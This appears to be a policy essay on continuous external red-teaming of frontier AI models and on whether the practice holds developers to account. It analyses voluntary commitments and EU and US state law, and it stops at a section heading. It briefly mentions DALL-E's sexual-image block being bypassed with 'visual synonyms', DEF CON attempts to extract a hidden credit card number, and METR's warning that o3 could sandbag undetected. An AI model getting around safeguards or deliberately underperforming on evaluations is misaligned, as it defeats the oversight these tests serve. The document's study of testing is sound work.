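# Continuous external red-teaming of AI models as a way to hold developers to account

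## What external red-teaming is and when it amounts to accountability

Red-teaming means testing a model or system by trying to make it fail or cause harm, as an adversary would. In external red-teaming, the testers come from outside the developer, the company that trains and releases the model. They may be academics, specialist firms, government institutes or members of the public. They typically write prompts, or long sequences of prompts, to draw out weapon instructions, private data or other output the developer has tried to prevent. Most attention goes to frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. In 2023, leading developers promised the White House outside testing, and some laws now refer to it. External red-teaming produces findings, which are specific results about a named model or developer. Whether it also holds the developer to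 account depends on what happens to those findings.

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) traces red-teaming to the devil's advocates of the Roman Catholic Church, military wargames and the "tiger teams" that checked the reliability of aerospace vehicles. By the 1960s the US military was using the term "red team" for people who played the Soviet side. The idea spread to computer security, and companies that had once threatened hackers began hiring them to attack the companies' own systems. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018. In 2022 Google DeepMind used one language model to generate attacks on another, OpenAI brought in outside experts to probe its image generator DALL-E 2, and Anthropic had crowdworkers write attacks on its models. In 2023 more than 2,200 people tried to make eight companies' language models fail at DEF CON, a large hacker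 conference.

The term "red-teaming" spread without agreement on its meaning. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, defined it as organized testing to find flaws in an AI system, usually done by dedicated teams using an attacker's methods. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues objected in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) that this definition doesn't specify which flaws count, who should look for them or what anyone must do about them. After DEF CON 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wrote in *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) that questions about method and purpose remained open.

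### How it differs from neighboring methods

A benchmark gives every model the same questions and scores the answers by the same rule, so researchers can compare scores across models and over time. A red-teamer adapts to whatever the model has just done, and can therefore find failures that nobody had thought to write a question for. But red-team results are harder to compare, because two teams with different skills and different amounts of time will get different results from the same model. Red-team results can be turned into benchmarks, though. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI took red-teamers' prompts against DALL-E 3, had GPT-4 generate more like them, and built an automated test from the enlarged set.

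An audit compares an organization's records and procedures with a standard. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier security researchers who warned that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one will share less about possible weaknesses. Engineers who expect to pass or fail have a reason to keep quiet about the weaknesses that a red team should examine first.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a flaw. Google and Facebook had made bounties a normal professional practice by the early 2010s. Bounty hunters choose their own targets, so a lack of reports about a risk may only mean that nobody looked for it. Bounties and red-teaming overlap somewhat, since Ahmad and colleagues count public contests with bounty prizes as one setting for red-teaming.

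Security professionals also distinguish red-teaming from penetration testing. A penetration test works systematically through a target's exposed technical weaknesses, whereas a traditional red team also examines the people and procedures around the technology. By that standard, much AI red-teaming is narrow. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) criticize AI red teams for concentrating on the model and neglecting the software around it, although a real attacker targets whichever part is weakest. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's team takes the broader view that red-teaming means emulating real attacks on complete systems.

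### Capabilities and safeguards

A red team can test what a model is able to do, or whether its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from doing harm, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans. OpenAI's campaigns have produced findings of both kinds. Red-teamers of GPT-4 discovered that it was capable of encoding and decoding text in formats such as Base64. Red-teamers of DALL-E found a weakness in its safeguards. They could get around its block on sexual images with "visual synonyms", that is, by describing something that merely looks like the forbidden subject. OpenAI strengthened the block before release.

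The two tests need different versions of the model, and a result from one is poor evidence about the other. If a fully protected model refuses a tester's request for help with a pathogen, the tester learns that this request failed, but not what the model is capable of. Finding that out requires a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, and testing that version doesn't show how well the public product resists attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, divides risk assessment in the same way. Developers first check whether a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold and, if it has, whether their mitigations reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The Forum adds that safety training often changes behavior only shallowly and leaves the harmful capability within reach. Readers of a red-team report therefore need to know early on which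 version the testers had.

### Who tests, and how often

An internal red team can start early and see commercially sensitive material, but its members are judging their own employer's product. Feffer and colleagues suspect that such a team may never recommend something as drastic as blocking a release.

Hiring outsiders brings in expertise the developer lacks and, as Ahmad and colleagues put it, reduces "real or perceived conflicts of interest". How much it reduces them depends on the arrangement. In the process they describe, OpenAI chooses the testers, the version of the model they get and the instructions they follow, and then synthesizes the results. Testers working on those terms can do excellent work but still answer only the questions the developer chose. An external tester is independent in the sense that matters for accountability when its pay, access and right to publish do not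 depend on what it finds, and many external testers do not meet that condition.

Frequency also matters. Two of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined lasted six or seven months, but both ended before release. Developers keep changing their models after release, and Ahmad and colleagues concede that a one-time exercise may underestimate the risks of an updated system or describe risks it no longer has. The Frontier Model Forum also concedes that the most dangerous attacks may be discovered only after deployment, when many different adversaries start trying. Continuous red-teaming repeats the testing after release, either on a schedule or after any material change, meaning a change to the model or its safeguards large enough to make an earlier result unreliable.

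Repeated testing can also provide evidence of the developer's conduct, which is what accountability is about. A single test before release shows the state of a model, but a second test can show whether the developer fixed the problems found in the first and whether the fixes held.

### Transparency and accountability

Accountability requires more than transparency, which only means that outsiders learn something. The standard definition comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. He describes a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum can be a person or a body such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences.

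Under this definition, transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because information can be published without going to a particular body that will scrutinize it. When Bovens wrote, some scholars thought that reporting, justifying and debating were enough for accountability, without consequences. Bovens thought that the possibility of sanctions, even if they are never imposed, distinguishes being held to account from handing over information without commitment.

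Bovens's test is less demanding than it first sounds. The obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit, so a red-teaming program can qualify even if no law requires it. The consequences can also be informal, and Bovens gives damaging publicity as an example. The forum does not have to impose them itself. Ombudsmen and audit offices usually cannot force anyone to act, but they report to a parliament or minister who can apply pressure. Bovens calls this diagonal accountability. It is probably the most realistic model for red-teaming, since an external tester cannot stop a release but can report to somebody who can. Bovens was writing about public institutions in the European Union, and a private company does not answer to voters, but his test still applies if the forum can be named.

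In a hypothetical case, a developer hires twelve chemists to attack its new model for three weeks. In 9 of 150 attempts, they obtain usable steps toward a toxic agent. The developer publishes these numbers in its system card, the document that developers release with a model to describe its tests and risks. It adds that it has "strengthened mitigations" and releases the model on the planned date. The disclosure provides transparency by telling the public something true and important, but it does not hold the developer to account. Nobody can require the company to say what it changed, the chemists do not get to repeat their attacks, and the company would have faced no consequences had it changed nothing.

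Now suppose the same twelve chemists must also send their findings to a regulator, which can demand a written explanation from the developer, order a retest and suspend the release if the answers are poor. The model and the findings are the same, but the developer now has to justify its decision to a body that can act on its answer. This meets Bovens's conditions even if the regulator approves the release.

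In a later article, *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010), Bovens distinguished this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, the quality people praise in an organization that behaves openly and responsibly. A developer that publishes unflattering results may well deserve that praise, but the mechanism matters when the developer would prefer not to publish them.

### The "security theater" criticism

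Critics saw early on that red-teaming could reassure the public without constraining anyone. In *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (2023), a policy brief from the research institute Data & Society, Friedler, Singh and colleagues pointed out that a red team can assess a system only on the tests it tries. They had watched the 2023 DEF CON event, where participants had 50-minute slots to attempt 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. Judges accepted about half of all submissions as successful attacks, but the organizers had fixed the challenges in advance, so the event could not uncover failures of a kind nobody had foreseen. Some participants doubted that it was red-teaming at all. Friedler and colleagues concluded that red-teaming does not work when it is "meant to be a seal of approval".

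Feffer and colleagues reached a harsher verdict after examining six exercises, including those on GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Coverage was uneven even within each exercise. Some crowdworkers who were short of time focused on the harms that were easiest to produce and neglected harder ones. All six exercises found problematic behavior, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Developers often gave few details about their fixes, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the fixes were sufficient. The researchers warned that under those conditions red-teaming could become "an approval-stamping process". They applied the phrase "security theater" to the habit of offering red-teaming as the answer to every worry about a model, not to red-teaming itself, and accepted that companies may use red-teaming well in private.

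Six cases from public reports, none later than 2023, cannot show how developers behave in general. Releasing a model after red-teaming is also not a sign of bad faith, because a developer that has found and repaired a flaw has a good reason to go ahead. The observation about fixes is more damaging, because outsiders who cannot check a repair cannot tell whether the developer made it or only announced it.

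The usual reply is that red-teaming was never supposed to prove a model safe and is one source of evidence among several. Feffer and colleagues partly support this themselves, since in every case they studied, red-teaming exposed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They would use it alongside audits and impact assessments, and Friedler and colleagues would add public consultation and government regulation. Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI agree that red-teaming is not a panacea.

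The reply addresses the complaint about coverage well, since other methods can cover areas that a red team did not. It does much less to address the complaint about the seal of approval, because a developer that is free to ignore one kind of evidence can also ignore all four.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and its critics largely agree on the method's limits. The Forum accepts that results depend heavily on the testers' skill, that even expert teams miss attacks, and that a lack of technical standards makes assessments hard to compare. It describes outside assessment as a complement to internal safety work, not a replacement for it. The Forum and its critics disagree over who decides the terms of testing. In the Forum's account, developers choose when to bring in outsiders and how deeply to involve them, and give them the minimum information necessary. Friedler and colleagues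 want external groups to have full and transparent access, their findings to be disclosed, and developers to commit, before testing starts, staff and money to fix the problems found. Ahmad and colleagues are closer to the critics on this than one might expect from a developer's paper. They conclude that red-teaming has to go together with thresholds set by someone outside the company and with "practices for accountability of discovered risks".

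## Establishing what a company has promised

A forum, in Bovens's sense, needs a standard to judge a developer against. Where no law applies, the standard is usually something the developer has promised, so anyone who designs or assesses a testing program should start by collecting the exact wording of the promise. The details to look for are who signed, which models the promise covers, what outside testing it includes, what the company must publish and when the promise lapses.

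### The White House commitments of 2023

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed a slightly different text that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024.

The first commitment in the July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, is "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". The operative sentence, a few lines later, commits companies to a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" program of red-teaming that makes use of "independent domain experts" and covers every major public release of a new model within scope. They also agree to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyber capabilities, tool use, self-replication,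 and societal risks such as bias.

Much of that sentence is open to interpretation. It does not define "independent", so an expert whom the company picks, pays and binds to secrecy could count. It sets no minimum number of experts, length of testing or level of access. The duty applies only to public releases of new models, so it does not cover updates to a model already released or models the company keeps to itself. Nautilus's *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI announced it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. The 2023 wording did not require OpenAI to have outsiders red-team that model, although outsiders would particularly want to test a model that its own maker considers too unsafe to release.

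Companies make a firmer commitment to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. The report should include "the results of adversarial testing conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment". Companies may leave out evaluations of dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible, and they decide when that is the case. The text sets no deadline, so a company that publishes its report a year after the release has arguably kept its word. Companies separately commit to set up bounties, contests or prizes for uninvited testers who report weaknesses, or to add their AI systems to existing bug bounty programs.

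The companies "intend" these commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The clause does not specify whose regulations count or who decides whether they cover the same issues. A company could argue that European rules ended its promise to the White House, and a critic could answer that only a US federal law would end it.

### Two scope clauses

The July and September texts are nearly identical, but they cover different models. In July, the model-specific commitments applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. In the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the comparison was with the signing company's own most advanced model.

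Suppose that, on a made-up scale of capability, the industry's best model scores 90, a company's best scores 70, and the company releases a new model that scores 80. The September clause requires red-teaming and a report because the new model beats the company's previous best, while the July clause requires neither because the model is below the industry's best. Most of the September signers were not building the industry's most powerful models, so the July wording would have required very little of them, which is presumably why it changed.

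The word "current" makes the July clause harder to apply. If it means July 2023, the baseline is GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and almost every flagship model released since 2024 is in scope. If it means the date of each release, the clause covers only models that take the overall lead, and a company whose models always come a close second is never bound by it. The list of examples favors the first reading, but a company could defend the second.

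Both clauses apply only if a model is more powerful "overall", and neither includes a way to measure that. A small model that is mediocre at most things but unusually good at virology would fall outside both.

The September text also adds qualifiers. Companies need to attend to the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and a phrase about privacy laws and contractual obligations now precedes the statement that red-teaming is essential. The first qualifier has a reasonable purpose, since nobody needs to test an image generator for its ability to copy itself, but it also lets the company decide which risks are relevant before any outsider has examined the model.

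### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, at a summit hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. The group was more international than the White House's. It included Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu AI from China, and most of the leading US developers, among them xAI, which had not signed in 2023.

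The Seoul text covers general-purpose models and systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Because matching is enough, the close second from the July example would have to comply.

Its main commitment is to publish a safety framework. Each company had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, and publish the framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In the extreme case, a company commits not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below the thresholds. This is a more serious commitment than any in the 2023 texts, though the company itself sets the thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them.

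The signers promise less about outside testing. They affirm external red-teaming for "severe and novel threats" as a current best practice, and their risk assessments should take account of external evaluations "as appropriate". They also agree to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments, academics and civil society take part in assessing risks. On a literal reading, a company could keep that promise by saying that no outsiders take part.

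Companies promise to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. The commitments have no end date. Companies may change their approach if they publish their reasons.

### The White House Accord of 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, although both companies had signed in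 July 2023.

The Accord concerns every company that trains and deploys frontier models, but it does not define "frontier models". It describes four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. A company should have internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. Monitoring models during training is an advance on 2023, when the duty to test began only with a public release.

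The outside evaluator's job is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". A red team could do that by attacking the controls, but an auditor could also satisfy the text by comparing logs and procedures with the company's own plan, without trying to make a model misbehave. The company decides what it intends its controls to do, so weak controls that work as designed would pass. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes a similar objection in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), arguing that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

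None of the four layers includes a duty to publish, even for the auditor's report, which goes to the board committee. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* lists other things the document lacks, including penalties, a supervising agency, named auditors and detailed technical standards. The document has no end date either, only a remark that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

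Lawyers and commentators have disagreed about whether the signers promised anything. Connor Martin used to negotiate binding agreements with companies for the US committee that screens foreign investment. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he objects that the signers wrote that they "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. He thinks a government lawyer would strike both words because nobody could prove such a statement false. He says the signers used the firmer "will" only when they undertook to meet regularly and set standards.

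Martin is right about the main clause, but the Accord ends with a stronger one, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". OpenAI has since treated that as a promise. When it announced agreements with four outside evaluators, it wrote that under the Accord "we agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Such statements are worth keeping on file, because a company that has publicly called a text an agreement will find it hard to call it an aspiration later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had separately committed the company that September to embedded assessors, external testers who work inside a developer for weeks or months with access to internal material.

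Administration officials met the six companies on December 3, 2026, and added some dates to the Accord. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to set up an internal team and "hire an external auditor" by December 31, 2026. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same day. These dates make the promise much easier to check, but the quoted wording on auditors does not include "independent". A company could also hire an auditor on time without saying what the auditor may see or report.

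### Measuring compliance from public documents

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed how well 16 companies had kept the 2023 promises. It scored what each had publicly disclosed about its behavior against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was 52%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero, so the other five must have averaged a little over 50%.

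These scores measure disclosure, which is related to conduct but can overstate or understate it. On a red-teaming rubric based on public documents, a company that gives three outside laboratories a month with its model but publishes nothing about it can score lower than one that has a consultant try a few prompts for an afternoon and writes in its system card that it "worked with independent experts". Security is particularly hard to score because a company may have good reasons to keep its defenses secret, and may receive a zero without having been negligent.

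A company that released no model covered by its commitment did not have to do any red-teaming, so a lack of evidence that it did would not show a broken promise. Where a commitment is vague, the people who write the rubric have to decide what would satisfy it, and a company could reasonably disagree with their interpretation.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies address the dependence on disclosure by proactively disclosing how they meet their public commitments, in a form that others can verify. This seems right, because the public can't distinguish a company that did the work and kept quiet from one that did nothing. For someone assessing a developer, a low score on such a rubric is a good reason to ask questions, but a high score is weak evidence that the testing was any good.

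### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

One case shows what can happen when somebody complains about a vaguely worded promise. On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it presented as its most capable model, without a safety report. Google said at the time that the release was "experimental" and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. About three weeks later, it published a short model card, which summarizes a model's design and tests. A fuller version at the end of April mentioned outside testing.

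In August 2025, TIME magazine reported that 60 members of the UK Parliament had signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. The parliamentarians objected that the public could use Gemini 2.5 for weeks before it could read about the safety tests. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable, and to name the government bodies and other outsiders that test each model, with the dates. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said that its models, including Gemini 2.5, go through rigorous safety checks, some of them by the UK's AI Security Institute and other third parties.

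Both sides could cite the Seoul commitments. Signers agreed to assess risks before deployment and to be publicly transparent about how they did so. A reader might fairly expect that transparency before millions of people were using the model. But the commitments set a deadline only for the safety framework, not for reports on individual models. Google also replied that outsiders had tested the model, which is a somewhat different issue from late publication.

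The parliamentarians might have had a better case under the White House commitments, which Google had also signed. Those require a report for each significant public release in scope, with no exception for releases that a company labels experimental. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked at or near the top of several public comparisons at release, so it was probably in scope even on the narrower reading of the July clause. But the commitments set no deadline, so Google could still have answered that the report was on its way.

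Google's explanation has some merit. Companies learn from limited trials, and a full report on a model that will change within weeks may soon be out of date. But the explanation is less convincing because Google had opened the model to the public, not just to a small group of testers. Nobody had the authority to settle the question. The parliamentarians acted as a forum in that they demanded an explanation and got one, but they could not make Google answer follow-up questions, and Google faced no consequence beyond the publicity.

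### A test for a checkable promise

A promise is checkable if two people, working independently and only from public information, would agree on whether the company had kept it. A promise about outside testing must therefore specify the models, the testers, the dates, what the company will publish, and what counts as a breach.

| Text | Models | Outside testers | Dates | Publication | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
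| White House, July 2023 | Beyond the industry frontier, with no measure | "Independent domain experts", unnamed | None | Test results, no deadline | Undefined |
| White House, September 2023 | Beyond the company's own best, with no measure | As in July | None | As in July | Undefined |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Level with or beyond the most advanced | External evaluators "as appropriate" | February 2025, for the framework only | Safety framework, with exceptions | Undefined, apart from thresholds each company sets |
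| Accord, September 2026 | "Frontier models", undefined | An external auditor or evaluator, unnamed | December 31, 2026, to hire an auditor | None | Undefined |

None of them passes. The breach column varies the least, probably because a company that defines a breach gives its critics wording they can later quote against it. Martin's standard for government agreements is higher still, since the law requires them to be effective and enforceable as well as verifiable. A company can make its own promise checkable, but someone else has to enforce it.

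The red-teaming sentence of 2023 could pass if a company rewrote it along these lines:

> Before we first offer a new general-purpose model to customers or the public, under any label, including "experimental" or "preview", we will give at least two external testers 20 working days to red-team it. We will name them in advance, and their pay, access and right to publish will not depend on what they find. They will test the version due for release and a version with reduced safeguards, and we will have them repeat the tests within 30 days of any material change. On the day of release, and within 30 days of each repeat, we will publish the testers' names, the dates and versions, the number of attempts and successes in each risk area, and our response to each finding. We may withhold details that would help someone cause serious harm, but we will list what we withheld. If we miss a step or date,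 we will announce the breach within five working days and will not widen access until we have completed the step. This promise runs until December 31, 2028.

The numbers are illustrative. A company could offer ten days instead of 20 and still pass, because the test is whether outsiders can check the promise, not how ambitious it is. The phrase "under any label" is there because of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and would have prevented the argument about experimental releases. The company still has to judge some things itself, mostly which changes are material and which details are dangerous, and a better draft would give examples of both.

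A developer's lawyer would probably be right to object that the new version is much longer than the old one and would attract fewer signatures. Fifteen companies might never have agreed on such a text in 2023, but a single company can adopt it without waiting for its rivals. The lawyer might also object that red-teaming methods are immature, since the 2023 commitments themselves call model evaluation "an open area of scientific inquiry", and that a detailed promise could lock companies into bad practice. This objection is weaker, because the rewritten promise leaves the methods to the testers and fixes only who they are, when they work and what the public gets to read.

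### Whether promises lead to law or delay it

The White House described the 2023 commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The idea is that companies that keep a promise hire staff, sign contracts with testers and get used to publishing, so a later law costs them less and meets less resistance. Legislators also get a text that industry has already accepted.

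Within about three months of the July commitments, the Biden administration issued an executive order, since revoked, that required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the government. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now also includes terms on outside evaluation. The Accord may also have changed some minds in Washington. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reported that Trump administration officials had distrusted many of the best-qualified evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favor slower AI development. The president's signature made outside evaluation respectable to people who might otherwise have opposed it. In *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the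 Accord "nonzero Actual Progress" and noted that the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had spoken in favor of transparency and external auditing.

Critics think promises mostly help companies delay regulation. In 2023 Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project called the commitments "a dream scenario" for AI firms, because the firms could ease the pressure for regulation and carry on as before. The Atlantic's *AI Companies Are Trying to Have It Both Ways* (2023), which quoted him, added that the companies were already taking many of the promised steps. Brandie Nonnecke of UC Berkeley told Tech Brew (2023) that the companies wanted to help write "the test by which they will be graded". According to Nautilus, the scientist Gary Marcus made the same complaint about the Accord, paraphrasing its first message as "We agree not to be regulated". Eastland likewise described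 the Accord as an attempt to sidestep new government rules. Even Mowshowitz, who welcomed it, expected another push within weeks for a moratorium that would stop states from passing their own AI laws.

It is hard to say which side is right, because nobody knows what Congress would have done without the promises. Congress often fails to regulate technology even when no company has promised anything. But the federal record counts against the more hopeful view. If voluntary promises in the United States were developing into law, the later texts should be more exact than the earlier ones. In 2023 the companies accepted a duty to publish test results. The single page they signed in 2026 contains no such duty, and Martin also judges it to be less detailed. The board committee and the December dates are improvements, but they don't make up for the loss of the duty to publish.

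Vague promises make the delay worse. A legislator cannot copy "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" into a statute, and a company that signed those words can claim to have complied whatever it does, which weakens the case for passing a statute. If a promise is precise and has an end date, like the rewritten one above, the company has to renew it or drop it in public when it expires. By then, legislators can see what it cost and whether the company kept it.

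## Establishing what the law requires

A law can provide most of what the promises lack, such as a deadline, an authority that can demand answers, and a penalty. As of December 2026, binding rules on frontier models apply in the European Union and California, and related laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. Few of these laws require developers to let outsiders attack their models, though the EU's rules come closest. California and New York require developers to disclose what outside testing they arranged, if any, and Illinois will add an annual audit. The US federal government examines some models before release under a framework that it calls voluntary and has not published.

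### The EU's duty to test

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and reduce systemic risks. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

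The article does not specify who does the testing. One of the Act's explanatory recitals mentions internal or independent external testing "as appropriate", so a developer can comply with the article using only its own staff.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further than the EU AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own evaluations. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act.

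The Code allows two exceptions to its requirement for outside evaluation. A developer can skip it for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full assessment. Roughly, the new model must score no higher on relevant capability tests and have no known differences that would increase the risk. A developer can also skip it if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

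The exception for similar models is sensible for a small model derived from a larger, well-tested one, and a developer would find it hard to justify using it for a new model that is the most capable it has built. The exception for failed searches is easier to abuse, because the developer runs the search and judges the applicants.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, was still working out who counts as qualified almost a year after the Code appeared. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop, tentatively set for July 15, on the independence and qualifications that evaluators hired under the Code should have. The AI Office planned to use their opinions to develop requirements. Strict requirements would exclude consultants who depend on a developer's goodwill, but they would also shrink the pool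 of candidates and make it easier for a developer to report that it found nobody qualified. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), Risto Uuk of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute proposes a public register of evaluators who have worked with the AI Office. This would help because outsiders could check whether the developer had approached the people on it.

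The Code's duties continue after release. Signatories must give external evaluators free access to the most capable public versions of their models and to the versions with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. They must also update their report to the AI Office when they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold. For their most capable models, they must update it at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model that has not changed. They have to publish only a summary of the report, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

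### The Commission's power to evaluate models itself

Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do it. It can do this when a developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The developer does not choose the tester, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access.

The Commission circulated draft rules for these evaluations in March 2026 and adopted them on July 20. They entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), the final text, allows the Commission to demand model weights, source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. Evaluators may inspect and modify the system's state while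 using it, and may receive every level of access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Uuk supported that rule because a developer that can watch the tests can adapt the model to them.

Uuk also explained why ordinary access through a programming interface is often not enough. When the evaluation organization METR tested OpenAI's o3 model, it warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have deliberately underperformed without METR noticing.

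The Commission fixed some of the weaknesses Uuk had identified in the draft. Experts must now declare their interests, and the Commission can dismiss one whose independence is in serious doubt. It did not adopt Uuk's proposals for a 12-month ban on joining a developer after an evaluation, an explicit right to test a version without safeguards, or a duty to publish a summary of the findings. The missing right to a version without safeguards probably matters least, because evaluators who have the weights and may modify the system can remove much of the refusal training themselves. The lack of a duty to publish is more serious, because the European Parliament and the public may never learn that the Commission tested a model, let alone what it found.

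The Commission nevertheless comes closer to Bovens's idea of a forum than any other body with power over frontier models. It can question the developer, judge the answers and impose a fine. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. But the regulation sets no schedule for evaluations and no minimum number, so the Commission need not conduct any.

### California, New York and Illinois

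California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also summarize their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended in 2026 to follow California's law, imposes very similar duties.

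Neither law requires a developer to use an outside evaluator. As under the Seoul commitments, a developer that truthfully writes "no third party tested this model" has complied. The laws improve on Seoul by making a false or missing statement a violation. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the developer with a turnover of 20 billion, $3 million is about 0.015% of annual turnover, so embarrassment will probably deter it more than the fine. California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, sued OpenAI over its testing practices in November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

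Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law uses the same template as California's and New York's but also requires an annual audit by an independent third party. The audits start on January 1, 2028, and the penalties match New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Lawyers describe the audit in the Illinois law differently. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it a safety audit of frontier models, which makes it sound like testing. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of the developer's compliance. The difference is large in practice, because a compliance auditor, like the one in the White House Accord, need not test the model at all. If a developer's framework commits it to outside red-teaming within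 30 days of every material change, the auditor can check whether that red-teaming happened. If the developer promises only to "consider external input where appropriate", the auditor has almost nothing to check. The Illinois law therefore makes the wording of a developer's promises more important.

### Voluntary testing by the US government

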